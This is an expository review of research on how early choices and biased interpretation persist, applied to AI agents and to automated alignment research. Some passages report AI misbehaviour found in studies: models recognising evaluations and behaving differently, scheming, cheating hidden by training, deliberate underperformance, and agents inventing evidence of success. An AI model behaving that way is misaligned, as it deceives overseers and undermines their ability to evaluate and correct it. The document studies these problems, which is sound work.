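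In this example, starting out 60% sure of the false hypothesis has the same effect as receiving one misleading signal, so the person again ends up wrong 51% of the time. A starting belief matters more when the evidence is weaker. When signals are correct only 55.1% of the time and *q* is still 1/3, a person who starts out 60% sure of the false hypothesis has nearly an 80% chance of never giving it up. Rabin and Schrag prove that as θ approaches one half, this chance approaches 100% for any *q* above zero. They add that people may not pay attention to evidence this weak.

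The threshold separates beliefs that fade from beliefs that grow, as a persistence of 1 does in the chain. It also determines how much misreading a field can recover from. If experiments point the right way 90% of the time, researchers can misread up to four in nine contrary results and still recover. If experiments point the right way only 55% of the time, the limit falls to one in eleven.

#### What rivals and records can reveal

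Rivals help most when they work independently. Suppose ten groups study the same question with θ at 0.6 and *q* at 1/3, each with its own evidence and no initial lean. Each has a 26% chance of becoming certain of the wrong answer, so the chance that all ten agree is only about 5%. If they disagreed, the field would know that some of them were wrong. If all ten had used an adviser that made them 60% sure of the false hypothesis at the outset, about half would end up wrong, and the majority view would be no better than a coin toss.

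People who disagree may not move closer together when they see the same ambiguous evidence. In a study by Plous that Rabin and Schrag describe, supporters and opponents of nuclear technology read identical accounts of the Three Mile Island accident and of a false military alert. Afterwards, 54% of the supporters were more in favor of it and 45% of the opponents were more opposed. Only 7% of each group moved the other way.

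A project's tally of results can mislead outsiders in a similar way. Suppose θ is 0.75, *q* is an extreme 0.95, and a person has counted five signals for A and two for B. The person thinks the odds are 27 to 1 in favor of A. An observer who knows about the bias and sees only the tally would put them at 0.62 to 1, which makes B more likely. Someone who has believed A throughout would read nearly any signal as support for A, so the two signals for B are the most informative ones in the record. Such mixed records are rare when the bias is this strong, and Rabin and Schrag show that a person's favored hypothesis is more likely right than wrong on average.

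The order of the results helps to interpret them. People who have recently changed their minds tend to be too cautious about the new belief, because they misread some of the earlier evidence for it. So if the ability-first team switches to the effort diagnosis at decision seven, that diagnosis probably deserves more confidence than the team gives it.

Nobody has measured *q* for research teams or research agents. Rabin and Schrag assume that *q* stays the same however strongly a person holds a belief, which they admit is unrealistic. They expect less misreading when feedback is objective, as with a multiple-choice test. A team looking at pass rates should therefore misread its results less often than one deciding whether a transcript shows confusion or indifference.

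### Evidence that nobody collects

In Rabin and Schrag's model, signals keep arriving whatever the person believes, but in research, what people believe also determines which evidence they get. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (He, 2018) studies this problem using managers who each have one job to fill. A manager who likes the first candidate makes an offer and never finds out who would have come next, while one who doesn't goes on to a second candidate. Each manager then passes on an opinion of the labor pool to the next manager.

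The managers in He's model also commit the gambler's fallacy. After a weak candidate they expect a strong one, much as people expect heads after a run of tails. Suppose candidates average 100 points with a standard deviation of 10, and managers continue only when the first candidate scores below 100. The candidates they pass over average 92, which is 8 points below the pool's average. If the fallacy leads managers to expect the second candidate to exceed the pool's average by half of that shortfall, they expect an extra 4 points. The second candidates average 100, because the draws are independent, so the managers conclude that the later pool averages only 96.

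Their successors expect less from a second search, so they settle for weaker first candidates. If they search again only when the first candidate scores below 95, the candidates they pass over average about 89, and the estimate of the later pool falls to about 94. The bad estimate leads to less searching, which produces data that make the estimate worse.

This error arises only when the fallacy and the missing data occur together. Managers without the fallacy would judge the pool correctly even from incomplete records, and managers with it would do so if they could see every candidate they might have interviewed. The player of the two-armed bandit went wrong without any fallacy because that player stopped collecting data on the better arm altogether, whereas some of He's managers always continue to a second candidate. People can correct for a partial sample if they understand how it arose,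 but they need some data to do so, and the ability-first team has none on effort.

He's model also implies that subsidizing longer searches would make beliefs more accurate, because managers would see what comes after a good first candidate as well as a bad one. A research team could similarly run its planned second experiment even when the first gave a satisfying answer.

#### A habit that kept working

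In one real case, chemists left evidence uncollected for years. Amines are nitrogen-containing molecules that chemists use as templates for growing metal oxide crystals. Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, counted 415 different amines in 5,010 published structures. Seventy of them, or 17%, appeared in 79% of the structures. The distribution fits a process in which popular choices become more popular, as in the urns with reinforcement.

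Jia and colleagues tested whether popular amines work better than others. They chose 55 amines that were easy to buy, with no significant difference in cost between the popular ones and the rest. Of these, 27 were popular, 16 were unpopular and 12 had never appeared in the database. The researchers planned ten reactions for each amine, choosing the acidity and the quantity of amine at random, and carried out 548 experiments. At least one good crystal formed for 17 of the 27 popular amines (63%) and for 21 of the other 28 (75%). The difference could easily be due to chance, and a comparison of 55 amines could miss a modest real advantage in either direction, but the results don't support the idea that the popular amines are popular because they work better.

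Over three years, three students in the laboratory had run 557 reactions to make vanadium borates, nearly all at pH 8, the value in the first published report. The random experiments produced crystals over a wide range of pH and were more likely to succeed at higher values.

A narrow research direction can keep producing results indefinitely, although wrong directions may stop doing so, according to the argument for self-correction. The amines chemists habitually used produced crystals, so failure never pushed chemists to try others. Only an experiment with a neglected amine could have shown that it worked too, and habit kept chemists from running one.

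Popularity isn't always a sign of bias, though. Jia and colleagues point out that 36% of entries in a large database of protein structures report using the additive polyethylene glycol. It works 59% of the time, so crystallographers may even be using it too little.

In 2019, Jia and colleagues trained classifiers, simple by today's standards, to predict which reactions would produce crystals, using either 467 reactions that people had chosen or 370 random ones. On 110 new experiments, the best classifier trained on human choices was right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the best one trained on random choices. Their predictions differed on 23 experiments. The classifier trained on human choices predicted that all 23 would fail, but 16 succeeded. A chemist following that classifier would have avoided conditions mainly because earlier chemists had avoided them.

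In *Rolling the dice again*, two of the researchers, Schrier and Norquist, look back on the work and write that choosing reactions at random is not the best strategy, only "better than relying on humans". Their laboratory has since started new projects by mapping the limits of each variable before trying to grow good crystals.

Newer and larger datasets still have gaps. The review *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation* names scarce data and selection bias as the main bottlenecks, because published collections leave out failed reactions. *Which Reaction Conditions Work on Drug-Like Molecules?* draws on 66,000 automated experiments, mostly on difficult reactions where a chemist's first attempts had failed. Its recommendation tool includes a new reagent only once there is enough data on it, so chemists have to deliberately add new reagents to their experiments.

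### How strong is correction in alignment research?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. If AI systems do much of this research, correcting its mistakes will depend on whether anyone can tell good work from bad. Carlsmith (2025) argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that this is much easier for some types of work than for others.

Some research has a clear numerical target, such as reducing how often a model cheats on its tasks. Much of the rest resembles ordinary experimental science, where researchers judge whether an experiment was well designed and whether a hypothesis fits the data. Physicists and biologists have a good record of eventually agreeing on such questions.

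Carlsmith worries most about what he calls conceptual research, which people have to evaluate before any experiment or proof can settle it. Examples include identifying new threats, defining agency and making an overall argument that a system is safe. People can judge this work only by thinking and arguing about it, as in philosophy or long-range forecasting, where disagreements last much longer than in the experimental sciences. Human experts already disagree about which alignment research is good. An AI system could exploit that uncertainty by producing work that appeals to its evaluators' biases, or the evaluators might be unable to judge the work at all.

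In terms of Rabin and Schrag's model, conceptual work combines a low θ with a high *q*, because arguments are weak signals that leave much room for interpretation. The effect on persistence can be large. Suppose persistence would be 1.2 without correction, contradictory results arrive at 40% of decisions, and the team recognizes half of them. Correction then happens at 20% of decisions, so persistence is 0.96 and the first tilt shrinks to about 70% of its size over nine further decisions. If contradictory results arrive at only 10% of decisions, persistence is 1.14 and the tilt more than triples over the same period. These rates are invented, but they show that weaker feedback alone can be enough to make a field's tilts grow instead of fade.

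#### Why Carlsmith thinks the problem is manageable

Carlsmith sets a modest target of AI systems that do alignment research as well as the best human experts. Reaching this target doesn't require people to evaluate superhuman work. He also expects companies to try hard to evaluate work without clear scores, because they want to automate such work in many fields.

Carlsmith mainly argues that experimental alignment research can improve the evaluation of conceptual research. Alignment researchers can examine a model's internals, alter them and rerun an experiment at computer speed, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain. If AI systems could do this research reliably, people could use a great deal of it to learn which methods help non-experts judge experts' arguments, and how well models that are trustworthy on easy problems behave on harder ones. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that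 reaching expert-level automated research won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

The weak point is the final step from work people can check to work they can't. An evaluation method might succeed on physics problems with known answers and fail on arguments about the nature of agency. Carlsmith acknowledges that tests are hardest to run in the fields most like conceptual alignment research. He also says that behavioral evidence breaks down if a model is scheming, meaning it deliberately misleads people to gain power.

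#### What is easy to score gets done first

The position paper *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) argues that automation will speed up AI capabilities research much more than alignment research. An automated researcher can improve code or mathematics by working toward a graded score. Lermen's example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems on which the best publicly reported score rose from about 20% in 2024 to over 85% by early 2026. Honesty and willingness to accept correction are much harder to define, let alone score.

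Lermen compares whole fields, but the same pressure can tilt a single project. An adviser trained on tasks with clear scores could favor the invented team's ability tests just because they produce a pass rate immediately.

A clear score can still be wrong, though. The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports on an OpenAI audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. So feedback in capabilities research is less reliable than Lermen suggests, although its errors are comparatively easy to find by checking the code.

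Errors in alignment scores can be harder to find because the model may behave differently when it detects a test. Lermen cites Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, in which probes of the model's internal states found signs that it recognized the test in about 29% of transcripts, while its written output mentioned this in only about 1%. Suppressing the internal representation of being tested modestly increased misbehavior. This kind of error makes the model look safer than it is, so repeating the same test won't average it out. If a test gave the wrong answer more than half the time, even a team that read every result correctly would grow more confident in a false conclusion.

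Carlsmith and Lermen disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both think that scores speed up research and that conceptual questions lack them. Carlsmith points out that some alignment work has numerical targets, including rates of flattery and of cheating. They still disagree about whether such numbers measure the property that matters. In an experiment Carlsmith cites, by Baker and colleagues (2025), training a model not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning hid its cheating without removing it, so a team that counted only the expressed intentions would have thought the training had worked.

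### Experiments with known answers

Alignment researchers can get much clearer feedback from experiments where they set the correct answer in advance. Carlsmith mentions a study by Marks and colleagues (2025) on whether auditing methods can detect hidden objectives in language models. When researchers plant the objective themselves, they know what an audit should find. They can also test a theory of a model's internal mechanism by altering that mechanism and checking whether the behavior changes as the theory predicts.

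Some of Carlsmith's proposals extend this to conceptual work. Researchers could insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and see whether AI assistance helps people find them. They could have one AI system argue for a true answer and another for a false one, and check which convinces a judge who doesn't know the answer. They could also ask a model to forecast events that happened after its training data ends. In each case, someone knows the right answer before the evaluation starts, so the evaluators can't explain away a wrong one.

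The invented team could test its own methods this way by taking a model that passes 60% of the tasks, training a copy to fail the hard ones on purpose, and running its ability tests on the copy. If the results again look like a planning deficit, the tests can't distinguish inability from deliberate failure. The team could learn this without first suspecting its diagnosis. However, a model trained to fail on purpose may behave differently from one that came to do so for other reasons.

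## Do AI agents fail through early mistakes or gradual drift?

When a task has a known answer, researchers can examine an agent's failed run to see when it went wrong. If most failures stem from one or two early decisions, a bias at the start of a project should do more harm than the same bias later. If agents go wrong gradually, no single decision deserves most of the attention. Studies from 2026 support both accounts, partly because they measure the timing of different events.

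### First errors and first symptoms

An agent can make an error many steps before the first symptom appears. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, describe a run in which GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, GPT-5 tried to switch to the repository's folder. The command failed without printing a message, and GPT-5 carried on as though it had worked, writing every page in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared at step 23, when GPT-5 tried to save the pages to the repository.

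Zhao and colleagues collected 1,794 runs by seven models, mostly from 2025, on 89 command-line tasks. The agents failed in 1,184 of them. Two people marked three points in each failed run, starting from a draft by Claude Opus 4.6. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, in runs with a median length of 27 steps. The point after which the agent never got back on course came at a median of about step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble came at about step 16. Agents usually had little time to recover, since the median gap between the decisive error and the point of no recovery was one step, although the gap was more than ten steps in 239 runs.

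These labels depend on hindsight, because the annotators knew that the run had failed. Agents also recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs. An annotator can see that an agent never corrected an early error, but not whether the same agent would have corrected it on another attempt from the same point. Given only the beginning of each run and not its outcome, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged fewer than 9% of failures before the point of no recovery.

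Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) cite that study in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* and found a similar pattern in 95 failed runs by teams of agents, most of them answering questions. The fault that led to the failure typically entered 18% of the way through, and the symptom followed after another 67% of the run. Claude did all the new annotation, using a rule to record the earliest fault whose consequences reached the failure. That rule favors early steps by definition. People had already marked a decisive step in 88 of these runs, and Claude's label was earlier than theirs in 37 runs, at the same step in 40 and later in 11. The researchers checked the 11 later cases by hand and say the next step is for people to check a larger subset.

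The same logs show that many agents failed even though they already had evidence of their error. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run ended, but the agents acted on it in only 7. We can't estimate from these counts how often agents misread contrary evidence, because agents that used it well would often have succeeded, and so would not be in the sample.

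Even careful annotators disagree about which steps are errors. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), annotators had to cite evidence for every error they marked in 50 failed runs, and their agreement was 0.538 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Automated tools can also place the error too late. *TrajAudit* (2026) presents a tool for finding the earliest decisive error. When the tool missed the annotated step, it picked a later one 81% of the time. It did worst on errors in the first fifth of a run, which are often flawed plans that the agent has not yet acted on.

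### What happens when an agent can't turn back

Forcing an agent's first move gives stronger evidence than labels. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, which answered questions by moving through a network of linked facts. Each network contained a route to the right answer. An agent that took the link that looked most promising at each step usually left the best route within its first few decisions and rarely recovered. Keeping several partial routes open only delayed the problem. An agent that simulated where each link would lead made its first mistake later and recovered more often.

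In some networks, the researchers built traps, which are links that look good at first but lead to poor results. All three strategies did equally well when the researchers forced the agents to start with a correct link, but all three failed when the researchers forced the agents into a trap.

The first move therefore caused the outcome in these networks. But the researchers designed the traps to lead to bad outcomes, and even the agent that looked ahead could not escape them. By contrast, a coding agent that opens the wrong file can usually open another. The experiment is a good model of research decisions that close off other options, such as using up the only available samples, but a poor model of decisions that a team can reverse by running another experiment.

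### When do separate runs diverge?

Two runs from the same start can also differ without either containing an error. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs from three models on 500 coding tasks. Two runs on the same task often produced their first differing token (a word or piece of a word) within the first few percent of the text. Runs diverged even at a temperature of zero, where a model should always pick the most likely token, because small numerical differences in the hardware and software still affect the output.

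Bjarnason and colleagues argue that these small differences cascade into different solution strategies. An agent's overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs, depending on the setup. However, the first difference need not have caused the later ones, because the agent keeps making new random choices throughout each run. Many differences also have no effect on the result. For example, one run might begin with "I'll look at the tests" and another with "Let me check the tests", and both then open the same file. In one setup, Devstral 2 had about a 49% chance of solving a randomly chosen task on all five attempts. If its runs diverged as early as the others, they must often have taken different routes to a correct solution.

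Comparing the actions taken in each run avoids counting differences that are only in wording. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026), four models each answered 200 questions ten times, using a search tool and a tool for opening documents. Llama 3.1 70B's runs had taken different actions by the second step on 50.5% of the questions, compared with 4–6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Llama's accuracy was 71.7% on the questions where its runs diverged early and 85.8% on the others. Mehta concludes that the first search query largely determines the rest of the run.

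Harder questions could also produce both varied searches and wrong answers, and this comparison does not adjust for difficulty. In a related test, Mehta used agreement between runs at step 2 to predict whether the majority answer would be right. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.49 for Llama and 0.60 for Claude, the best of the four models. Early divergence can't explain most of Claude's mistakes, since 61% of them came on questions where its ten runs followed at most two different paths.

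#### Settling early on a right or wrong answer

Early agreement might be a better guide to correctness than early disagreement. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, tested this by comparing hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes internally, across ten runs of Llama 3.1 70B on each of 100 questions. The more similar the hidden states for a question were at step 4, the less its runs varied in length (a correlation of −0.35). Two other models showed the same pattern.

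Similarity did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It averaged 0.903 on the 62 questions that Llama nearly always got right and 0.932 on the 21 where it was nearly always wrong but mostly gave the same answer. The difference was not statistically significant.

Much of the apparent settling came from shared evidence. Runs that retrieved similar text had similar hidden states and behaved similarly. When Mehta and Datta adjusted for the overlap in retrieved text, the correlation between hidden states and later behavior almost disappeared. They also told Llama at step 3 to commit to a strategy. Its runs varied 28% less in length than after an equally long filler instruction, but accuracy was 90.8%, compared with 90.2% after the filler and 92.3% with no added instruction. An agent that settles early is more predictable, but its answers still need checking.

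### The case for gradual drift

The main evidence for drift comes from *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026), which analyzed about 7,000 runs by 22 models on 108 office and programming tasks. Each model had attempted each task three times, and Lee compared each model's successes and failures on the same task to remove differences in model ability and task difficulty. The main analysis covers 488 model-task pairs with both outcomes.

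To measure drift, Lee listed the tools used by more than half of the successful runs on a task, excluding runs by the model's own family. A run's score is the number of tools it shares with this list divided by the number that appear in either the run or the list, so a run that used exactly the listed tools scores 1. Over complete runs, successes scored 0.060 higher than failures on average. Lee then measured this gap at five stages, using an analysis that gives a somewhat smaller gap for the complete run.

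| Share of the run completed | Lead of successful runs over failed ones | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.002 | 0.74 |
| 25% | 0.011 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.012 | 0.09 |
| 75% | 0.015 | 0.043 |
| 100% | 0.039 | below 0.0001 |

Lee concludes that a single mistake near the start can't be the usual cause of failure, because it would have produced an early gap. Two other results support this. Runs that started with an unusual tool succeeded about as often as the rest, and runs that left the list sooner did not fail more often.

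The table supports this less clearly than the p-values suggest. The gap becomes statistically significant at the 75% mark, but it is only 0.003 larger there than at the halfway mark. Over 60% of the final gap appears in the last quarter of the run. By then the failure may be causing the gap, since an agent that is already failing may try unusual tools because it is stuck, or may stop before it needs the last tools on the list.

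#### Could this measure detect an early fork?

An invented example shows how the measure can miss an early mistake. Successful runs on a task use six tools to correct a customer's order. Two agents each search for the customer and open a record, but one opens the record of another person with the same name. Both have used the same two tools, so both score 2/6. The mistaken agent continues normally through five of the six tools until the totals don't match, then tries two tools that aren't on the list and gives up. It scores 5/8, while the successful agent scores 1. Their scores differ only late in the run, although the mistaken agent's second call caused the failure.

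Lee's measure records the names of the tools an agent uses but not what the agent asked them to do, because finer records would leave too few comparable cases. It can therefore rule out a common early fork between tools, but it can't detect a fork between two files, two search terms or two interpretations of the same result until the agent's choice of tools changes.

The comparison between runs also doesn't establish that straying from the listed tools causes failure. Runs vary by chance, but nobody assigned some agents to use the listed tools and others to stray. A single random misreading could lead an agent both to use unusual tools and to fail. Lee acknowledges that some such unobserved factor could explain the result, and proposes an experiment that would steer some runs back toward the listed tools.

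#### Does one stray call cause the next?

Lee also found that agents were more likely to call a tool outside the list if their previous call was outside it. The chance rose by 22.7 percentage points from a baseline of 18.1%. The increase was 24.7 points in failed runs and 20.7 in successful ones. Lee interprets this as self-reinforcing drift.

Stray calls can cluster without causing each other. Suppose an agent makes 20 calls, and a locked file in the middle of the task forces it to make four stray calls in a row. Three of the four stray calls (75%) are followed by another stray call, compared with only one of the 15 ordinary calls before the final call (about 7%). Yet the locked file caused each stray call, not the call before it. Lee's analysis adjusts for how often each run strays overall, but this doesn't remove the effect of a difficult stretch within a run.

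Even if the whole 22.7 points were causal, the effect would be too small to build up. If each call depended only on the one before, a stray call would raise the chance of straying by 22.7 points at the next call, 5 points at the second, and 1 point at the third. This corresponds to a persistence of about 0.23 in the chain model. One stray call would cause about 0.3 more on average, and the agent's next call would return to the list more often than not. Damage could still build up in other ways, such as a stray call leaving a false statement in the agent's context, but that wouldn't be visible in the sequence of tool names.

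Lee's estimate of the benefit of restarting runs depends on the same causal reading. Lee estimates that if a monitor restarted the third of runs with the lowest scores at the 75% mark, their success rate would rise by 8.8 percentage points, from 44.9% to 53.7%. Lee did not restart any agents, so the estimate assumes that a restarted agent would follow the list as closely as successful runs do, and that doing so would make it succeed more often. The estimate also covers only tasks on which the model sometimes succeeds, and a monitor would not have a list of those tasks in advance.

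### Restarting agents in the middle of a failed run

The most direct way to find out when a run goes wrong is to resume it from a given step many times and count how often the agent succeeds. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this for coding agents in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They define *V*(*h*<sub>*t*</sub>) as the probability that the agent succeeds when it continues from *h*<sub>*t*</sub>, its history after step *t*, with the steps it has left. In a failed run, this probability starts at the agent's usual success rate on the task and ends at zero. The loss at step *t* is *V*(*h*<sub>*t*−1</sub>) − *V*(*h*<sub>*t*</sub>), and the losses over the run add up to the starting probability.

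The researchers first had Qwen3.6-27B attempt 150 tasks eight times each, then selected 47 failed runs on tasks it had solved between two and six times. They rebuilt the agent's files and messages at selected steps in these runs and let it continue, about 330 times per run. In one run, the agent's chance of success was 9 in 32 just before step 6. At step 6, it searched for a file and focused on the wrong part of the program. None of its 32 attempts from just after step 6 succeeded.

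Shen and colleagues call a failure a cliff if the largest single drop makes up at least half of the run's drops added together, and erosion otherwise. They found 17 cliffs and 30 erosions. The largest drop typically came 28% of the way through, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came at or before the agent's first change to the code. A second, weaker model had 20 cliffs and 40 erosions, and its largest drop typically came 27% of the way through. That model often ran out of steps, so part of its measured loss may reflect having fewer steps left more than a bad decision.

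Both accounts of failure are partly right. The most damaging step tends to come early, while the agent is still reading, but in nearly two thirds of the failures the other steps together did more damage than that one. The position of the largest drop is also uncertain in a single run, especially when several small drops are close in size. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure on curves like the ones they had measured, it found the exact step only 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time.

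Restarting also let the researchers check labels made in hindsight. Four AI judges marked the first mistake in each run, and the researchers tested 95 of the marked steps. The agent's chance of success did not fall at 64 of them. A human annotator did somewhat better, with no fall at 5 of 10 tested steps. These steps may still have been mistakes that the agent usually recovered from. This doesn't refute the median of step 7 from Zhao and colleagues, who used a different procedure with two human reviewers, but it is a reason to run the same test on their labels.

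Shen and colleagues also tried real restarts on the 30 runs in which, at some point, starting over had looked clearly better than continuing. That point came after seven steps on average. The restarted agents succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% if they had continued. This supports restarting some runs early, but it doesn't test Lee's proposal, which would intervene much later and choose runs by their tools.

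### How far do the findings agree?

Much of the disagreement disappears when the events are side by side.

| Event | Type of task | Typical timing |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs first differ in wording | Coding | Often in the first few percent of the text |
| Two runs first take different actions | Answering questions | By step 2 on 4–6% of questions for two models, and on 50.5% for another |
| The earliest fault that leads to failure | Mostly answering questions | 18% of the way through |
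| The decisive error, judged in hindsight | Command-line work | Step 7 in runs of 27 steps |
| The largest drop in the chance of success | Coding | 27–28% of the way through |
| The first visible symptom | Command-line work | Step 16 in runs of 27 steps |
| A detectable difference in the tools used | Office and programming work | 75% of the way through |

One sequence could produce most of these timings. The agent forms a wrong idea while it is still reading, acts on it with ordinary tools, sees the first sign of trouble after the midpoint of the run, and then tries unusual tools or gives up. Lee's measure would detect only the last stage. If so, Lee recorded the same kind of failure as Zhao and colleagues, but at a different point in the run.

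But Shen and colleagues tracked the chance of success directly and still found that most failures were erosions, so the choice of measure can't explain away gradual failure. The type of task also matters. Agents in the networks with traps couldn't go back, so one move settled the result. An agent that can reread files and run tests has more chances both to recover and to make mistakes. Consistent with this, Lee found a stronger link between tool choice and success on tasks with shorter runs, and suggests that a short run leaves an agent less time to correct its course.

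### From tool use to research

These experiments mostly measure random variation between runs, whereas a biased adviser pushes runs in a consistent direction. Lee, and separately Shen and colleagues, compared runs of the same model on tasks where it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. A bias that affects every run equally would cancel out in those comparisons, and if it were strong enough to make the model fail every time, the task would be left out of the analysis. In Lee's data, the model failed all three attempts in 65% of the pairs, and some of those failures could come from a wrong first idea that all three runs shared. A bias may spread through a run as a chance mistake does, because the agent builds on its record in both cases, but these comparisons can't confirm that.

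The steps are also much smaller than research decisions. Shen and colleagues' main agent took 61 steps per task on average, and each step was typically one command or a few. A research agent might need that many steps to run one experiment. A mistake 28% of the way through such a run could fall within the first of the invented team's ten decisions. The results are therefore better evidence of how one experiment goes wrong than of how the first experiment affects the tenth.

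The question also stays fixed during each task, as it did in Xiao and Yu's searches. A coding agent with a wrong diagnosis still has to make the same tests pass, while a research agent can respond to a puzzling result by changing its question. The change could help it recover from a bad start, or it could make its wrong idea harder to detect.

Research also often lacks a standard route to compare a run with. Lee notes that the measure works less well when a task has several valid solutions, and a research fork by definition has more than one reasonable next step. An agent that found a better method by using an unusual tool would count as drifting.

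Finally, each of these tasks had an answer or a test that could reveal failure. In 26% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent claimed success and invented evidence for it, usually after it could no longer recover. The tests revealed that these claims were false. If the hypothetical team's agent reported a planning deficit after measuring only ability, no error message would appear at step 16 or later, and the next project could start from that diagnosis.

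## How far do early choices settle the course of AI-run research?

A research agent can work on an open-ended problem for days and keep raising its score without leaving its initial approach. An early choice could therefore shape the whole project without causing a visible failure, whereas in the tool-use tasks a test eventually exposed a wrong choice. One way to find out how often this happens is to run the same project many times and check whether the runs end with the same approach.

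### Eight runs of the same agent

*Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 13 long tasks. In one, the agent packs irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. In others, it attacks a cipher, locates a source of groundwater contamination from well readings, or designs a very small image classifier. The agent writes a program, submits it for an automatic score, and uses the score to decide what to try next. A typical run took between 5 and 107 hours, depending on the task.

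Eight runs on p171, a programming contest task, used the same model and instructions and started from scratch. Their final scores ranged from 68.3 to 100. Each run stalled for long stretches at a different level from the others, and a lot of extra computing did not close the gaps. Because the runs had the same setup, these differences came from chance alone.

The runs could have differed in how well they refined the same idea or in which idea they pursued. To find out which, Cai and colleagues had a language model rewrite up to 51 versions of the program from each run as plain specifications, which removed similarities in coding style. The model then compared the specifications three at a time and ranked the pairs by how alike their approaches were. The researchers used these rankings to draw a map on which similar programs lie close together. Across five tasks, the maps reproduced 85% of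 the comparisons the researchers had held back for checking. Guessing would reproduce 50%, and a rule that treats programs from the same run as more alike would reproduce 56%.

On the map of p171, a contest task, the eight runs settled into five regions, which Cai and colleagues call "idea basins". Later versions of a program generally stayed near the earlier ones. On another contest task, AHC014, the region a run settled in was related to how well it did. The two best runs shared one region, and all the others were in a second.

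The same model wrote the specifications and judged them, so the maps reflect that model's judgments of similarity. The pattern also didn't hold in job-shop scheduling, where the agent assigns operations to machines. In that task, the regions overlapped heavily and runs moved freely between them. The final scores were also closer together, and the researchers draw no conclusions about basins from it.

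The runs stayed in their regions even though the agents' software periodically replaced the older part of the context with a summary, which might have weakened the influence of early reasoning.

### Branching the run and clearing the context

In Cai and colleagues' remedy, four agents start from scratch and work separately. After each has used about 6% of the total budget, only the one with the highest score continues. When a third of the budget is gone, the software copies that agent's files to four new branches, each with an empty context, and lets them work for another 6% each. It keeps only the best branch, then repeats this branching and selection at two thirds of the budget.

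Under this schedule, more than half of the budget goes to branches that the software later drops. The branching method still did better than spending the whole budget on one run. On a scale where 0 is the worst run on a task and 1 is the best, it averaged 0.78, compared with 0.47 for single runs. Splitting the budget among four separate runs and keeping the best result gave 0.54. Single runs did better on only one of the 13 tasks, the cipher, where they recovered about 155 of 200 secrets on average, compared with about 145 for the branching method.

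Branching and clearing can each be used alone, and the researchers tested this on 11 of the tasks.

| Method | Average score | Tasks on which its average beat that of single runs |
|---|---|---|
| Single run | 0.45 | – |
| Clearing the context only | 0.55 | 6 of 11 |
| Branching only | 0.57 | 10 of 11 |
| Both | 0.71 | 10 of 11 |

Clearing the context alone gave mixed results. On one contest task, it produced by far the best average of any method, 160.8 compared with 129.7 for clearing combined with branching, but on five tasks it did worse than not intervening. Most of these averages come from only five runs, so some of the differences on single tasks may be chance. The results probably varied because an agent with a fresh context may find a better or worse approach, and without other branches there are no alternatives to choose from. Branching alone provides alternatives, but all four branches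 inherit the reasoning that led to the current approach, which makes them more likely to continue it.

The improvement from clearing suggests that early choices influence later work partly through the agent's written record, one of the four channels by which a suggestion can affect later questions. Clearing does not affect another channel, because the new branches still inherit all the code and tools from earlier work.

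#### A late change of direction

An agent can still change course late in a run. On the packing task, the software split one run into four branches at 71% of the budget. Three branches stayed almost exactly where they were on the map. The fourth moved to a different region with its first submission, a jump 43 times as long as the median step in a single run. After the first quarter of the budget, no single run made a step longer than 4.4 times the median. When the map was drawn a second way, the jump was only about 10 times the median, but still more than twice as long as any single run's step. The branched run finished at 93.9, while the median single run scored 84.6.

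The early choice was therefore reversible, but it tended to persist. The first 71% of the work didn't prevent the agent from reaching the new region, yet three of the four branches stayed in the old one even without the old context. Either the inherited files kept them there, or the model tends to produce the same idea again when given the same problem, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

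Telling a branch to try something else did not measurably help it win. In each later round, two of the four branches received an instruction to pick a different approach from the current one. One of these branches won 81 of the 178 rounds (46%), which is consistent with the 50% expected if the instruction made no difference. This count measures only which branch won, so the instruction may still have sent agents to new regions that were no better.

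It is also hard to tell when an agent is stuck. In early trials, the software branched a run only after its score had stopped improving, and 15 of 25 runs used up their budgets before branching, partly because tiny improvements kept restarting the wait. The chemists' habit of using popular amines persisted for a similar reason.

This remedy is hard to use in other research mainly because it relied on an automatic score to choose the winning branch. The invented team could easily open a second branch that tests effort, but it has no score for judging which branch is closer to the right diagnosis. The remedy is even harder to apply to Carlsmith's conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by argument. Even where a score exists, each new branch has only 6% of the budget to overtake the others, so the method favors ideas that produce results quickly.

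### Agents that commit too soon

Other studies also find that agents explore mostly at the start. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) sorted the reasoning of an agent running Qwen3-32B into strategic exploration, refinement and bug fixing. Most of the strategic exploration came in the first quarter of a run, and the agents in the study narrowed their search faster than people did. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, had newer agents improve scientific models in fields from astronomy to ecology. On each of 20 benchmarks, at least one agent beat the best published result, but the agents quickly settled into adjusting engineering details.

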